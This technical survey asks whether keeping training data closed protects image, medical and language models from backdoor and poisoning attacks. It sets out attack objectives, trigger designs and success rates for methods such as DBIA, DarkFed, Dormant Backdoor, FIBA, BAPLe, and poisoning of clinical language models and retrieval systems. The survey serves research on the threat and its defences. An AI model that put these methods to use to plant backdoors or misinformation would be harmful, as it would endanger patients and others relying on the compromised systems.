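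Feng and colleagues divide backdoor attacks the same way. They write that attackers who supply models depend on controlling a model's release and may leave detectable traces, while attackers who poison data depend on getting samples into the training data.

### Why unrelated data damages a model

An attacker can take a set of unrelated images, add the trigger to a few of them, label those with the target class and continue training the victim's model on the set. The model learns the backdoor easily because the trigger is the same on every image. But training on new data also overwrites weights that the old task depends on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In ordinary poisoning, the victim's own clean data prevents this because the model trains on it alongside the poisoned data.

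In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two ImageNet classifiers on celebrity portraits, using the BadNets method of training. The attack success rates (ASRs) were 99.95% and 100%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 80.56% and 70.52% to 0.1%. With 1,000 classes, a model that gives the same answer to every image is right 0.1% of the time. If that answer is the target class, the model also has an ASR of 100%, so a high ASR means little unless clean accuracy is reported too.

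Attackers can limit the damage by restricting how much the weights change, or by penalising differences between the altered model's outputs and the clean model's.

### DBIA

In *DBIA*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021) relied on restricting the weights, changing at most 6% of them and capping how far each one could move. They attacked vision transformers, image networks that use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each part of an image counts. The team first designed a trigger that draws most of the model's attention, so that the unrelated background would matter less during fine-tuning.

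Their substitute data was 2,000 small photographs, taken from CIFAR-10 for the ImageNet models and from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 models. None of the CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to a CIFAR-10 class.

| Victim's task | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT | 80.90% | 78.75% | 79.25% |
| ImageNet | DeiT | 82.72% | 81.57% | 97.38% |
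| ImageNet | Swin | 82.36% | 81.10% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 99.35% | 96.64% | 99.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeiT | 97.82% | 96.12% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin | 98.40% | 95.52% | 73.37% |

The team stopped fine-tuning once the backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered substitute images. In two of the six cases, it worked on less than 80% of triggered images from the victim's task. A real attacker without task data could not have measured this lower success rate.

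The method worked poorly on convolutional networks, an older design. On ResNet-50, the ASR reached only 33.65%, and clean accuracy fell from 73.90% to 61.55%. Lv, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the poorer attention maps available for such networks. They did not repeat any of the attacks with related data, so their results alone cannot show how much the substitute images contributed to the poor performance.

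### Copying the clean model's outputs

Lv, Yue and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DBIA, found a more general solution two years later. Their attacker downloads or steals a clean model $f$ and fine-tunes a copy $f'$ on substitute data $D_s$, adding the trigger to a subset $D_p$:

$$\min_{f'}\;\sum_{x\in D_s} L\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{x\in D_p} L\big(f'(T(x,t)),\,k\big)$$

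The second sum plants the backdoor, and the first keeps the copy's outputs close to the clean model's on ordinary substitute images. A celebrity portrait may fit none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the clean model still gives it a score for each one. The attacker needs only those scores, not a correct label. A copy that reproduces the clean model's scores on many images has probably kept most of what the original learned.

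The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. The team raised it when the backdoor lagged and lowered it when the outputs drifted, judging both on substitute data. With a fixed weight, clean accuracy fell by 10.7 to 14.0 points on three tasks. The table shows results with the adjustable weight.

| Victim's task | Substitute data | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
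| Traffic signs | Everyday photographs (CIFAR-100) | 98.08% | 96.10% | 94.46% |
| Face recognition | Another face collection | 79.08% | 77.22% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, minus overlapping images | 90.38% | 89.37% | 99.71% |
| Film reviews | News sentences | 83.55% | 81.70% | 100% |
| Income, from census records | Forest records | 80.62% | 80.65% | 98.19% |

The film and income tasks have only two classes, so even the clean models gave the attacker's answer on 51% and 60% of triggered inputs. Some of the data was also more closely related than the team's description suggests. The two face collections are similar in input type and general task, and CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 only in its classes. The forest records are the most convincing case, because they share only a tabular format with the census data.

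The team also compared related and unrelated data directly, on two ImageNet classifiers.

| Attacker's images | ViT accuracy | ViT ASR | VGG16 accuracy | VGG16 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ImageNet images | 80.54% | 99.95% | 70.47% | 100% |
| Celebrity portraits | 79.74% | 100% | 69.87% | 99.31% |
| Collages of four portraits | 80.22% | 100% | 70.16% | 99.02% |

Related images preserved at most 0.8 points more accuracy and raised the ASR by at most one point. Elsewhere the paper gives accuracies of 80.22% and 70.16% with plain portraits, which would make the accuracy difference even smaller. DBIA reached only 79.25% on a ViT trained for the same task, so its method probably contributed more to the low figure than its unrelated data did.

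Real data mattered when the trigger was small. On CIFAR-10, with an 8×8-pixel trigger, the attack worked almost as well as BadNets with the original training data (99.71% against 99.89%). With a 4×4 trigger, BadNets still reached 95.27%, but the attack with substitute data fell to 51.97%. Optimising the small trigger on the model raised this to 90.77%. As with DBIA, an attacker testing on substitute images would have overestimated the attack's success, because the plain 4×4 trigger worked on 74.16% of them.

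### DarkFed and random noise

Participants in federated learning send in changes to the shared model, so a malicious participant can partly change the model directly. Li, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *DarkFed* that two earlier attacks had success rates of about 98% when a fifth of the participants were malicious, but only about 0.5% when 1% were, even against a very simple defence. They proposed that an attacker could increase the malicious share by adding fake participants, such as emulated phones. Fake participants have no real records, so the attack has to work without any.

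The team first tested the idea on single models, outside a federation. They used the objective of Lv, Yue and colleagues and compared six data sources, including three kinds of random noise. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Attacker's data | CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-100 model | Traffic-sign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.17% / 100% | 78.97% / 100% | 93.17% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.14% / 100% | 79.09% / 100% | 93.13% / 100% |
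| Traffic signs | 88.93% / 99.81% | 78.46% / 100% | 93.34% / 100% |
| Noise, wide spread | 88.90% / 98.36% | 78.06% / 96.72% | 93.08% / 99.35% |
| Noise, all pixel values equally likely | 89.06% / 93.19% | 78.17% / 95.45% | 93.23% / 97.99% |
| Noise, narrow spread | 89.02% / 79.63% | 78.19% / 75.25% | 92.60% / 83.54% |

The attacker's choice among the real image collections hardly mattered. Traffic signs worked nearly as well as CIFAR-10's own images for attacking a CIFAR-10 model, and noise lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most. The narrow noise gave a clearly lower attack success rate (ASR), which the team attributes to its lack of variety. All the success rates are slightly too high because the team counted images that already belonged to the target class.

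Li, Wan and colleagues kept the weight $\lambda$ fixed at 1, and accuracy still fell only a little. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen 13.7 points when Lv, Yue and colleagues used a fixed weight, so the loss seems to depend on training details that neither team isolated.

In the federated experiments, the team simulated 100 participants, 20 of them fake, and started from a nearly trained model. They added terms that made the fake updates look more like honest ones. With traffic signs as the fake participants' data, DarkFed had an average ASR of 98.92% on a CIFAR-10 model across plain averaging and four defences, compared with 98.63% for the best earlier attack, which used real task data. Average clean accuracy was 89.90% for DarkFed and 90.00% for the earlier attack. When the fake participants held only noise, DarkFed's ASR was still close to 90%.

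Unrelated data is therefore not much of a handicap in this setting, but creating the fake participants could be difficult. An app with millions of users may struggle to tell an emulated phone from a real one, but five hospitals training a model together would notice if an unknown sixth tried to join.

### Editing the parameters

The attacks described so far all fine-tune the model on some data. Data Free Backdoor Attacks (DFBA), a 2024 method by Cao and colleagues, instead changes the model's parameters directly. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) places it among attacks that require detailed access to a model's internals.

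BadNets suggests why an attacker with that access might need no data. There, training on a large number of poisoned images produced the filters that detected the trigger. Someone who knows the trigger and can write to the weights could in principle set up a detector by hand and connect it to the target class. Most other weights could stay as they were, so there would be little forgetting to repair. (DFBA is easy to confuse with DFB, the clean-label poisoning attack by Ma and colleagues.)

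An older method, TrojanNet, leaves the existing parameters alone and attaches a small extra network that looks for the trigger. In a comparison by Lv, Yue and colleagues, it had an ASR of 99.85% on an ImageNet classifier and lowered its accuracy by 0.47 points. But defenders can easily find the extra network, which also reacted to clean celebrity portraits as though they carried the trigger. Editing weights inside the original network avoids this visible addition, but the change may still be detectable. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claims of stealth for earlier attacks of this kind typically rest on heuristics or on specific named defences.

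### An attack without a trigger

*A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether extra data helps an attacker who starts with almost none. The attacker downloads a face-recognition model and wants it to identify Alice, who was not in its training data, as Candy, who is allowed into the building. The attacker's only data are photographs of Alice. This is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because Alice carries no sticker or pattern and her face serves as the trigger.

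The team fine-tuned the model to label Alice as Candy while keeping its outputs and attention maps close to the original's. They also penalised changes to important weights:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is an original weight, $\hat\theta_i$ is its new value, and $F_i$ is an estimate of how much the model's predictions depend on that weight. The attacker can calculate $F_i$ using only the photographs of Alice. Because the model has no fixed pattern to memorise, the team did not expect a very high ASR and counted the attack as complete if the ASR was comparable to the model's ordinary accuracy.

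The attacker uses the same photographs of Alice both to change the model's answer for her and to hold its answers steady, and these aims conflict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that too much emphasis on steadiness lowered the attack success rate (ASR), partly because of this conflict. An auxiliary dataset separates the two aims, because the attacker can use other people's faces to hold the answers steady.

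Auxiliary faces improved both the ASR and the clean accuracy, but auxiliary images for a CIFAR-100 model brought little improvement. The team's explanation is that faces resemble one another, so the auxiliary faces matched the victim's data well, whereas the classes of CIFAR-100 vary widely. The auxiliary faces also came from the same collection as the victim's, which is about as close a match as an attacker could hope for. Images reconstructed from the face model by model inversion gave part of the benefit without any outside data. Similar data was therefore useful in this attack but not necessary.

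### Dormant Backdoor

These methods all start from a model that already performs the victim's task. Many organisations instead download a general pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own records, which can erase a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues had addressed this in text models by using proxy data to estimate which way fine-tuning would move the weights. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes that idea further. The attacker publishes an image model whose backdoor hardly works until the victim fine-tunes it.

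The attacker simulates a short period of fine-tuning on proxy data, which turns the published weights $\theta$ into $\theta'$. They then adjust the published weights and the trigger $\delta$ together:

$$\min_{\theta,\delta}\; L\big(M(x+\delta;\theta'),k\big)+\lambda_u L\big(M(x;\theta'),y\big)+\lambda_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x;\theta_c)\,\|\,P(x;\theta)\big)$$

The first term rewards a backdoor that works after the simulated fine-tuning, and the second rewards accuracy on clean images at that stage. The third compares the published model's predicted probabilities $P$ with those of a clean model $\theta_c$, so that the two behave alike before fine-tuning. When the team left out the simulation, the backdoor already worked on 85% of triggered images before fine-tuning.

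In the main test, the attacker had only ImageNet, and the victim fine-tuned CLIP on one of five other datasets. The last column shows how well a BadNets backdoor survived the same fine-tuning.

| Victim's data | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | BadNets ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 96.26% | 95.64% | 0.13% | 99.16% | 4.49% |
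| Flowers102 | 90.63% | 88.86% | 0.11% | 99.19% | 20.58% |
| Food101 | 84.88% | 85.23% | 0.61% | 99.63% | 40.15% |
| OxfordPets | 92.36% | 92.03% | 0.12% | 99.58% | 56.98% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 75.56% | 76.71% | 0.24% | 99.67% | 63.58% |

In a second test, the attacker had half the classes of the victim's collection and the victim used the other half. This more similar data raised the final ASR by no more than 0.4 points.

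Li, Wang and colleagues' claim that the attack requires no knowledge of the victim's task is stronger than their experiments support. The target was always the first class of each dataset, and an attacker who knew nothing about the task could not know which classes it had. Such an attacker could target a common concept such as "dog" and hope that the victim's classes include it, but this would be unlikely to work against a model that grades tumours. The proxy data was also related to the victims' data, because ImageNet is a broad collection of photographs and all five victims used photographs. Finally, the victims had only 16 training images per class. On Caltech101, the ASR never fell below 94% when the method and length of fine-tuning changed, but fine-tuning on thousands of scans per class might change the weights much more.

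### The first premise for attackers who can change the model

In these experiments, attackers with write access to the model did not need data like the victim's to plant an effective backdoor. Wherever a team compared related and unrelated real data using the same method and trigger, related data gained the attacker about a point or less. The larger losses occurred with small triggers and low-variety noise, both of which an attacker can avoid.

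The premise may still hold for attackers who can only contribute data, particularly if they cannot falsify labels. DarkFed does not contradict this, because its fake participants contribute model updates. It therefore matters for a closed archive whether partners send in records or model updates.

One objection is that write access to a model is hard to get. A hospital that trains its own model, runs it on its own machines and never publishes it gives outsiders nothing to alter. An attacker would have to break in or recruit an insider. Anyone with that access could probably reach the patient records too, so an attack that needs no data adds little to the danger for such a hospital.

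Model-sharing platforms weaken this objection, because an attacker can download a model, alter it and upload the result under a plausible name. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attacker who only needs to be able to publish to a platform that victims download from. That attacker changes the template that formats a language model's conversations and leaves the weights alone, but an attacker could distribute altered weights the same way. The victim still has to choose the altered copy over the original.

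Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, has introduced model signing and automated scanning, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that few publishers use them and that platforms share no standard way to verify a model's integrity. The same survey notes that SafeTensors, a safer file format, guards against malicious code in a model file but not against malicious behaviour in the model. Similarly, a signature can confirm who published a model but not whether the publisher is honest.

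A hospital that keeps its archive closed can therefore still end up fine-tuning a model that an attacker has backdoored. Dormant Backdoor shows that this attack can work when the attacker and the victim both use everyday photographs. None of these teams tested whether a backdoor planted using photographs would survive fine-tuning on medical scans.

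## Data scarcity in medicine

Researchers have released large collections of the more common kinds of medical images, and the main published attacks on medical models all use such collections. This weakens the second premise of the argument for closed data, that outsiders cannot get data like the victim's. The premise should be strongest in medicine, because privacy rules keep most patient records inside hospitals.

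### Which medical data is scarce

Common types of medical image are plentiful, and an attacker who needs a few dozen pictures of melanoma can download them. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that ISIC-2019, a public collection of magnified skin photographs, has 25,331 images in eight diagnostic categories. *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) used even larger collections, including 97,477 training images of the retina and 165,466 of kidney cells.

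Medical image datasets are much smaller when someone has to mark up each image by hand. KiTS-19, a set of CT scans with the kidneys and tumours outlined, has only 210 cases. Each case contains many slices, so the dataset has far more than 210 images, but they show few different tumours.

Data on rare diseases is even harder to find. A million ordinary chest X-rays would not help someone who needs forty that show one uncommon lung disease. Images from one hospital also share the quirks of its scanners and settings, so data that matches a particular hospital's equipment can be scarce. Hospitals tend to keep the finished images and discard the scanner's raw measurements, so an outsider would find few raw measurements to download.

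Linked patient records are probably the scarcest medical data. A model that predicts how a patient will fare may need scans, blood tests, prescriptions and outcomes for the same person over several years. An attacker can't assemble such records from separate public collections, because nothing connects the patients in one to those in another. The MIMIC collections of hospital records are a partial exception, although researchers need credentials to use them.

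A clean-label attacker also needs a model that responds to roughly the right features. For common types of medical images, the attacker can use public medical counterparts of CLIP. MedCLIP was trained on chest X-rays, BioMedCLIP on millions of captioned medical images, and PLIP and QuiltNet on microscope images of tissue.

### What the published attacks gave the attacker

Feng, Ma and colleagues add triggers to finished medical images, as do Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*. *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a method called LTGM to put the trigger into a scanner's raw measurements.

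The other attacks exploit the ways hospitals adapt existing models. *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor while adapting a large medical model with a few images. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that backdoor works on other models and proposes a defence. Arazzi and colleagues study a malicious participant in a form of federated learning.

| Study | Victim's data | Attacker's data | Poisoning rate | ASR |
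|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIBA | Skin photographs (ISIC-2019) | Same training set | 10% | 99.5% |
| FIBA | Kidney CT (KiTS-19) | Same training set | 30% | 71.4% |
| FIBA | Endoscopy video frames (EAD-2019) | Same training set | 20% | 16.6% |
| Nikulins and colleagues | Brain MRI (BraTS) | Same training set | 10% | 96–100% |
| Nikulins and colleagues | Skin photographs (ISIC) | Same training set | 10% of one class | 96% |
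| LTGM | Chest CT, 160 cases | Same training set | Not stated | 98.4% |
| BAPLe | Six X-ray and tissue collections | The user's own images, 32 per class | 5% | 90.4–100% |
| BAPLe++ | Six X-ray and tissue collections | The user's own images, 32 per class | 5% | 82.0–100% |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Three MedMNIST collections | Another half of the same collection | 1% | 77.1–96.7% |

In every study except the last, the attacker has the same images that the victim's model trains on. This is realistic if a developer trains on ISIC, which anyone can download. But if a hospital trains on a closed archive, the attacker would have to be an insider or a contractor. None of the results shows what an outsider with only similar images could do.

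Researchers could test that by preparing an attack on one hospital's images and trying it against a model trained on another's. Hanif and colleagues used three separate collections of chest X-rays that could be used for such a test, but they prepared and tested each backdoor within a single collection.

All six studies also use dirty-label attacks, the kind in which similar data matters least.

### Triggers that need no medical data

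FIBA's trigger comes from an everyday photograph. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase carries most of what people recognise, such as the outline of a lesion. Feng, Ma and colleagues leave the phase of the medical image alone and blend some of the photograph's amplitude into it:

$$A'=\big[(1-\alpha)A_x+\alpha A_t\big]\mathcal{M}+A_x(1-\mathcal{M})$$

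Here $A_x$ and $A_t$ are the amplitudes of the medical image and the photograph, the mask $\mathcal{M}$ selects the lowest frequencies, and $\alpha$ is 0.15 or 0.20. Reversing the transform gives an image that looks much like the original.

The attacker's choice of photograph hardly matters. A grey picture, a photograph of an animal and one of a person all gave success rates above 99% on skin lesions. At first, photographs other than the chosen one also activated the backdoor 83% of the time. The team reduced this to 7% by also training on correctly labelled images that carried the amplitudes of other photographs.

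On skin lesions, a simple white-square trigger of the BadNets kind worked as well as FIBA, with a success rate of 99.85%. FIBA's advantages are that it is harder to see and that it can attack models that outline structures in an image, where a patch may cover pixels the model has to classify. In the kidney scans, FIBA made the model label 71.4% of tumour pixels as healthy organ, compared with 59.0% for the patch, but the patch's results varied widely, so FIBA's advantage there is uncertain. In the endoscopy test, where the model had to locate faults in video frames, no method's success rate exceeded 17%.

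Nikulins and colleagues based a trigger on the standard format of medical images. Brain MRI scans have a black background in which every pixel has the value zero, and the team changed all the zeros to ones. Three different networks then classified all 150 tumour-free test images with the trigger as showing a tumour. Anyone who has seen a brain scan could think of this trigger. However, it is fragile, because many developers rescale pixel values before training, which can undo the change. The team did not include this step.

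For skin photographs, the same team used pen marks that clinicians had left next to lesions. They found 335 marked photographs, 294 of them benign, and labelled all 335 malignant. These made up 10% of the malignant class and 5% of the whole set. The resulting model classified pen-marked lesions as malignant 96% of the time. A hospital could create this backdoor by accident if its doctors marked suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones.

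As with BadNets, the attackers needed no related data to design these triggers, but they still put them on many of the victim's own images. Feng, Ma and colleagues trained each skin model on about 16,900 images and poisoned a tenth of every training batch, which requires control over training. It is therefore unclear how much a clinic that submits forty images could achieve with the medical triggers.

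### A trigger learned from the victim's scans

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray energy passes through the body from many angles, and a computer reconstructs an image from these measurements. A trigger added to the measurements can spread across the image in unpredictable ways. LTGM searches for a trigger that changes the diagnosis but barely changes the image.

The attacker first trains a diagnostic model on clean data. For each training scan, they calculate one map showing which points matter to the reconstruction and another showing which matter to the diagnosis. They combine the two maps and sum the results over all scans to get a single trigger $T$. (The paper's final formula sums only the reconstruction maps, which contradicts its description.) They then retrain the model with altered measurements $y+\alpha T$, where $y$ is the original measurement and $\alpha$ sets the trigger's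 strength.

The LTGM team compared this trigger with simpler ones. The last column shows how closely the reconstructed picture matches the original, using a standard measure in decibels. Higher values mean a closer match.

| Trigger | ASR | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 98.13% | 16.17 |
| FIBA, from one reconstructed picture | 99.61% | 37.86 |
| FIBA, from measured data | 92.08% | 34.05 |
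| LTGM, ignoring picture quality | 100% | 5.31 |
| LTGM | 98.38% | 42.00 |

Learning the trigger from the whole training set made it less visible but no more successful. A FIBA trigger based on a single scan had a slightly higher attack success rate, as did a version of LTGM that ruined the image. This suggests that the main disadvantage for an attacker who cannot read the training set would be a more visible trigger, although nobody has tested a trigger learned from another hospital's scans.

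The diagnostic results probably overstate accuracy. The team split the images at random rather than by patient, so slices from one person's chest could appear in both the training and test sets. This may help explain why the clean model was 99.83% accurate with only 160 cases, all from one imaging centre in Iran.

The team also claims that an attacker needs access only to the scanner. Scanner access may be enough to activate an existing backdoor, but the attacker also trains the diagnostic model on poisoned data with false labels to plant it. A technician who can tamper with the scanner does not necessarily control the diagnoses that doctors record.

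### Small training sets and BAPLe

A hospital with few labelled images may adapt a public medical model instead of training its own. The models that Hanif and colleagues attacked, like CLIP, match an image to captions, such as "a histopathology image of" followed by the name of a tissue type. In *prompt learning*, the developer replaces the hand-written wording with a short sequence of learned numbers, $p$, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

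Hanif and colleagues imagine a hospital that sends some labelled images to an outside company and asks for a prompt suited to its task. A malicious company learns the prompt and a faint trigger $\delta$ together:

$$\min_{p,\,\delta}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_c}L\big(f(x;p),y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_p}L\big(f(B(x);p),k\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}_c$ and $\mathcal{D}_p$ are the clean and poisoned images, $k$ is the target class, and $B$ adds the faint trigger and a small visible patch. The full method weights the two sums. In one test, the patch alone reached 82.8%, the faint trigger alone 93.7%, and both together 99.9%.

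The team also varied the number of images per class in a nine-class collection of colon tissue images. The third column below shows how many images would be poisoned at a 5% rate.

| Images per class | Images in total | 5% of total | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 36 | 1.8 | 53.5% |
| 8 | 72 | 3.6 | 61.3% |
| 12 | 108 | 5.4 | 93.8% |
| 16 | 144 | 7.2 | 88.7% |
| 32 | 288 | 14.4 | 99.9% |

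With two images per class, the attack may have failed simply because a 5% poisoning rate left less than one image to poison, so the result does not necessarily show that extreme scarcity defeats the attack. With 12 images per class, about five poisoned images would have been enough for a success rate above 90%. The exact numbers are uncertain because Hanif and colleagues describe their standard setting as 8 poisoned images out of 288, which is 2.8% rather than 5%.

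Scarcity can make poisoning easier because a handful of images is a large share of a small training set. The company training the model is also a much more powerful attacker than a poisoner, since it sees every image the hospital sends and could poison as many as it liked. Keeping the rest of the hospital's archive closed would not stop it.

The backdoor usually had little effect on ordinary accuracy. One exception was MedCLIP on MIMIC chest X-rays, where accuracy fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, a drop that a hospital with a reliable test set could notice.

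### Moving and repairing a backdoored prompt

Prompts are small and easy to share, so an attacker could also publish one for others to download. Khan and colleagues tested the case where the user's model differs from the one the attacker prepared the prompt for. They moved the prompt and the trigger to a second model without further training, then compared the result with a backdoor prepared on that second model.

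The success rate of backdoors prepared on MedCLIP fell by less than ten percentage points when they were moved to BioMedCLIP, but backdoors moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP weakened considerably. This may be because BioMedCLIP is easier to attack. When Hanif and colleagues tried the plain BadNets patch with prompt learning, it succeeded at least 94% of the time on BioMedCLIP and at most 51% of the time on MedCLIP. Between the two tissue models, backdoors transferred about equally well in both directions, though their success varied with the image collection.

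These experiments changed the model but kept the dataset the same. For a closed archive, changing the dataset is the more important test, because an attacker who publishes a prompt would not normally have the downloader's images. If a prompt learned on public X-rays kept its backdoor at a hospital with different scanners and patients, the attacker would not need the hospital's records.

The proposed defence, DePLe, also works without changing the model. The defender trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the suspect one:

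$$\min_{p}\;L_{\mathrm{ce}}-L_{\mathrm{fd}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. $L_{\mathrm{fd}}$ measures how far the new prompt's class descriptions are from the suspect prompt's, and it is subtracted so that a greater distance lowers the total loss.

DePLe's results were uneven. On one set of chest X-rays with MedCLIP, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.6% to 5.1%. On colon tissue with QuiltNet, the rate fell only from 95.5% to 66.6%. Compressing the images brought it lower, to 45.3%, but reduced accuracy. In four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the backdoor still worked more than half the time after the repair. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors, since even a clean model sometimes misclassifies an image as the target class.

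The defence needs clean, labelled images, which are hard to find for a rare disease. A defender who has them could also discard the suspect prompt and train a new one in the usual way. Khan and colleagues found that retraining lost the improvements in clean accuracy that DePLe sometimes produced.

### Federated transfer learning

The study by Arazzi and colleagues comes closest to testing an attack by an outsider. In federated transfer learning, a server trains a feature extractor on public data and freezes it. Hospitals then use their private records to train only the final layers, which turn the features into a diagnosis.

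Freezing the extractor makes backdoors harder to plant, because the network cannot learn new features to detect an arbitrary trigger. On everyday photographs, older attacks with fixed patterns succeeded less than 5% of the time. Arazzi and colleagues therefore build the trigger from features that the extractor already recognises. They find the part of an image that most influences the model and replace it with a pattern that affects the model in the same way as real images of the target class. On the same photographs, this attack succeeded between 68.5% and 91.1% of the time.

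They then tried the attack on three medical collections. In the default setting, one of ten participants was malicious.

| Collection | Standard trigger | Less visible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue (PathMNIST) | 83.7% | 65.0% |
| Retinal scans (OCTMNIST) | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Kidney cells (TissueMNIST) | 77.1% | 65.2% |

The attacker could not read the other participants' records. However, the team had split each image collection in half, divided one half among the participants as private data, and used the other half as "public" data. The attacker therefore had images with the same classes as the private data and a similar distribution, which is close to ideal surrogate data. Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement is idealised and that real public data may differ considerably from the private data in its labels and images.

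The number of poisoned images is also unclear. The paper defines the 1% rate as a share of the malicious participant's own data, but elsewhere gives it as about 1% of the whole training set, which would be roughly ten times as many images.

Unlike attacks that use arbitrary triggers, this one depends on related data. Restricting access to records would not necessarily keep that data from an attacker, because every participant in the targeted system receives the public dataset and the frozen extractor. It is still unclear how well the attack works when the public images come from a different hospital.

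### Medical text

Medical language models are a separate case because much medical writing is public. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) notes that models such as BioBERT were trained on biomedical articles, while others, including GatorTron, were trained on de-identified patient records. An attacker can access BioBERT's training articles but not GatorTron's patient records.

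*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. Unlike a triggered backdoor, this general poisoning needs no special phrase to activate it, so the false claims can appear in answers to ordinary questions.

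The attacker in that study needs only believable false text and a way to get it into the training data, not patient records. According to the study's supplement, most of the medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts, which are public sources of medical research. Depression, strokes and blood pressure come up often, while the names of particular drugs are among the least frequent terms. False claims about a rarely mentioned drug might be easier to plant, because the training data would contain fewer accurate passages about it.

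BadCLM, a method in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, plants a triggered backdoor in four clinical language models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The attacker fine-tunes the models on patient records from MIMIC-III, with an added training objective that strengthens the backdoor by acting on the models' attention. As in most of the image studies, the attacker has the task's own training data, so the result does not show whether public medical articles could replace patient records in preparing such an attack.

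*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) covers malicious instructions and malicious fine-tuning. The instructions do not change the model, so they are not backdoors. Malicious fine-tuning would create a backdoor only if the harmful behaviour depended on a trigger.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack on systems that look up reference material before answering a question about a medical image. The attacker corrupts that material instead of the training data. With clean references, GPT-4o answered true-or-false questions about one set of chest X-rays correctly 89.6% of the time on average. With poisoned ones, its accuracy fell to 77.9% or 80.4%, depending on how the system searched for references. This is also general poisoning, and restricting access to training records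 would not prevent it.

### The second premise in medicine

Surrogate data is publicly available in some areas of medicine. Outsiders can download tens of thousands of images of skin lesions, retinas and tissue, as well as models trained on similar images. They can also read much of the text used to train medical language models. A hospital that closes its archive of common scans to outsiders therefore removes only one of several sources.

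The premise is more plausible for rare diseases, images with expert outlines, raw scanner data and linked patient histories. An outsider may not find even the few dozen target-class samples that a clean-label attack needs. But hospital staff, partner institutions and contractors are the most likely to have such data, and BAPLe shows that a contractor could do a lot with a few hundred images. For these kinds of data, scarcity reduces the number of possible attackers more than it limits what each can do.

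It is still unclear how much protection that narrowing provides. Measuring it would require preparing clean-label attacks on one hospital's images and testing them on a model trained on another's, which none of the medical studies here did. Their high success rates therefore do not show whether closed records would stop an outsider.

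## Data scarcity in industry and engineering

The second premise of the argument for closed data, that outsiders cannot get data like the victim's, is most likely to be true in industry. Outsiders who want data like a hospital's can often download scans of the same organ from another hospital, whereas they may find that nobody has published anything close to a factory's data. How well the premise holds depends on the field. Outsiders can collect thousands of Android malware samples, but they are unlikely to find the maintenance history of a particular power station.

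### How industrial data differs from medical data

Medical researchers publish patient data with the names removed because other researchers need it. A manufacturer has less reason to publish its process records, and competitors could use them to learn how often its machines fail or how it makes its product.

The records also depend on the particular machine. Two pumps of the same model can vibrate differently because one stands on concrete and the other on a steel frame, or because one is older. An attacker with records from the wrong pump faces the same problem as one with X-rays from the wrong scanner, except that the target pump may be the only source of suitable records.

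Much industrial data consists of time series, such as vibration or voltage readings, or of tables that mix measurements with codes for machines, shifts and alarms. Public models such as CLIP were not built for either type of data. Photographs of parts on an assembly line are an exception, but the satellite-image test showed that general CLIP helps less as pictures differ more from everyday subjects.

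Faults are also rare. Suppose a pump sends one reading a minute and fails three times in a year, with ten hours of warning signs before each failure. Only 1,800 of its 525,600 readings, or about 0.3%, show a developing fault.

This shortage hinders some attackers much more than others. An attacker who wants to cause false alarms has "fault" as the target class, so a clean-label attack would require genuine examples of faults, and even the owner has few of those. An attacker who wants to hide faults has "normal" as the target class, and normal readings are the most plentiful data in the plant. The scarcity of fault data therefore offers little protection against attacks that hide faults, which are the more dangerous kind.

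### Fault detection in a simulated power grid

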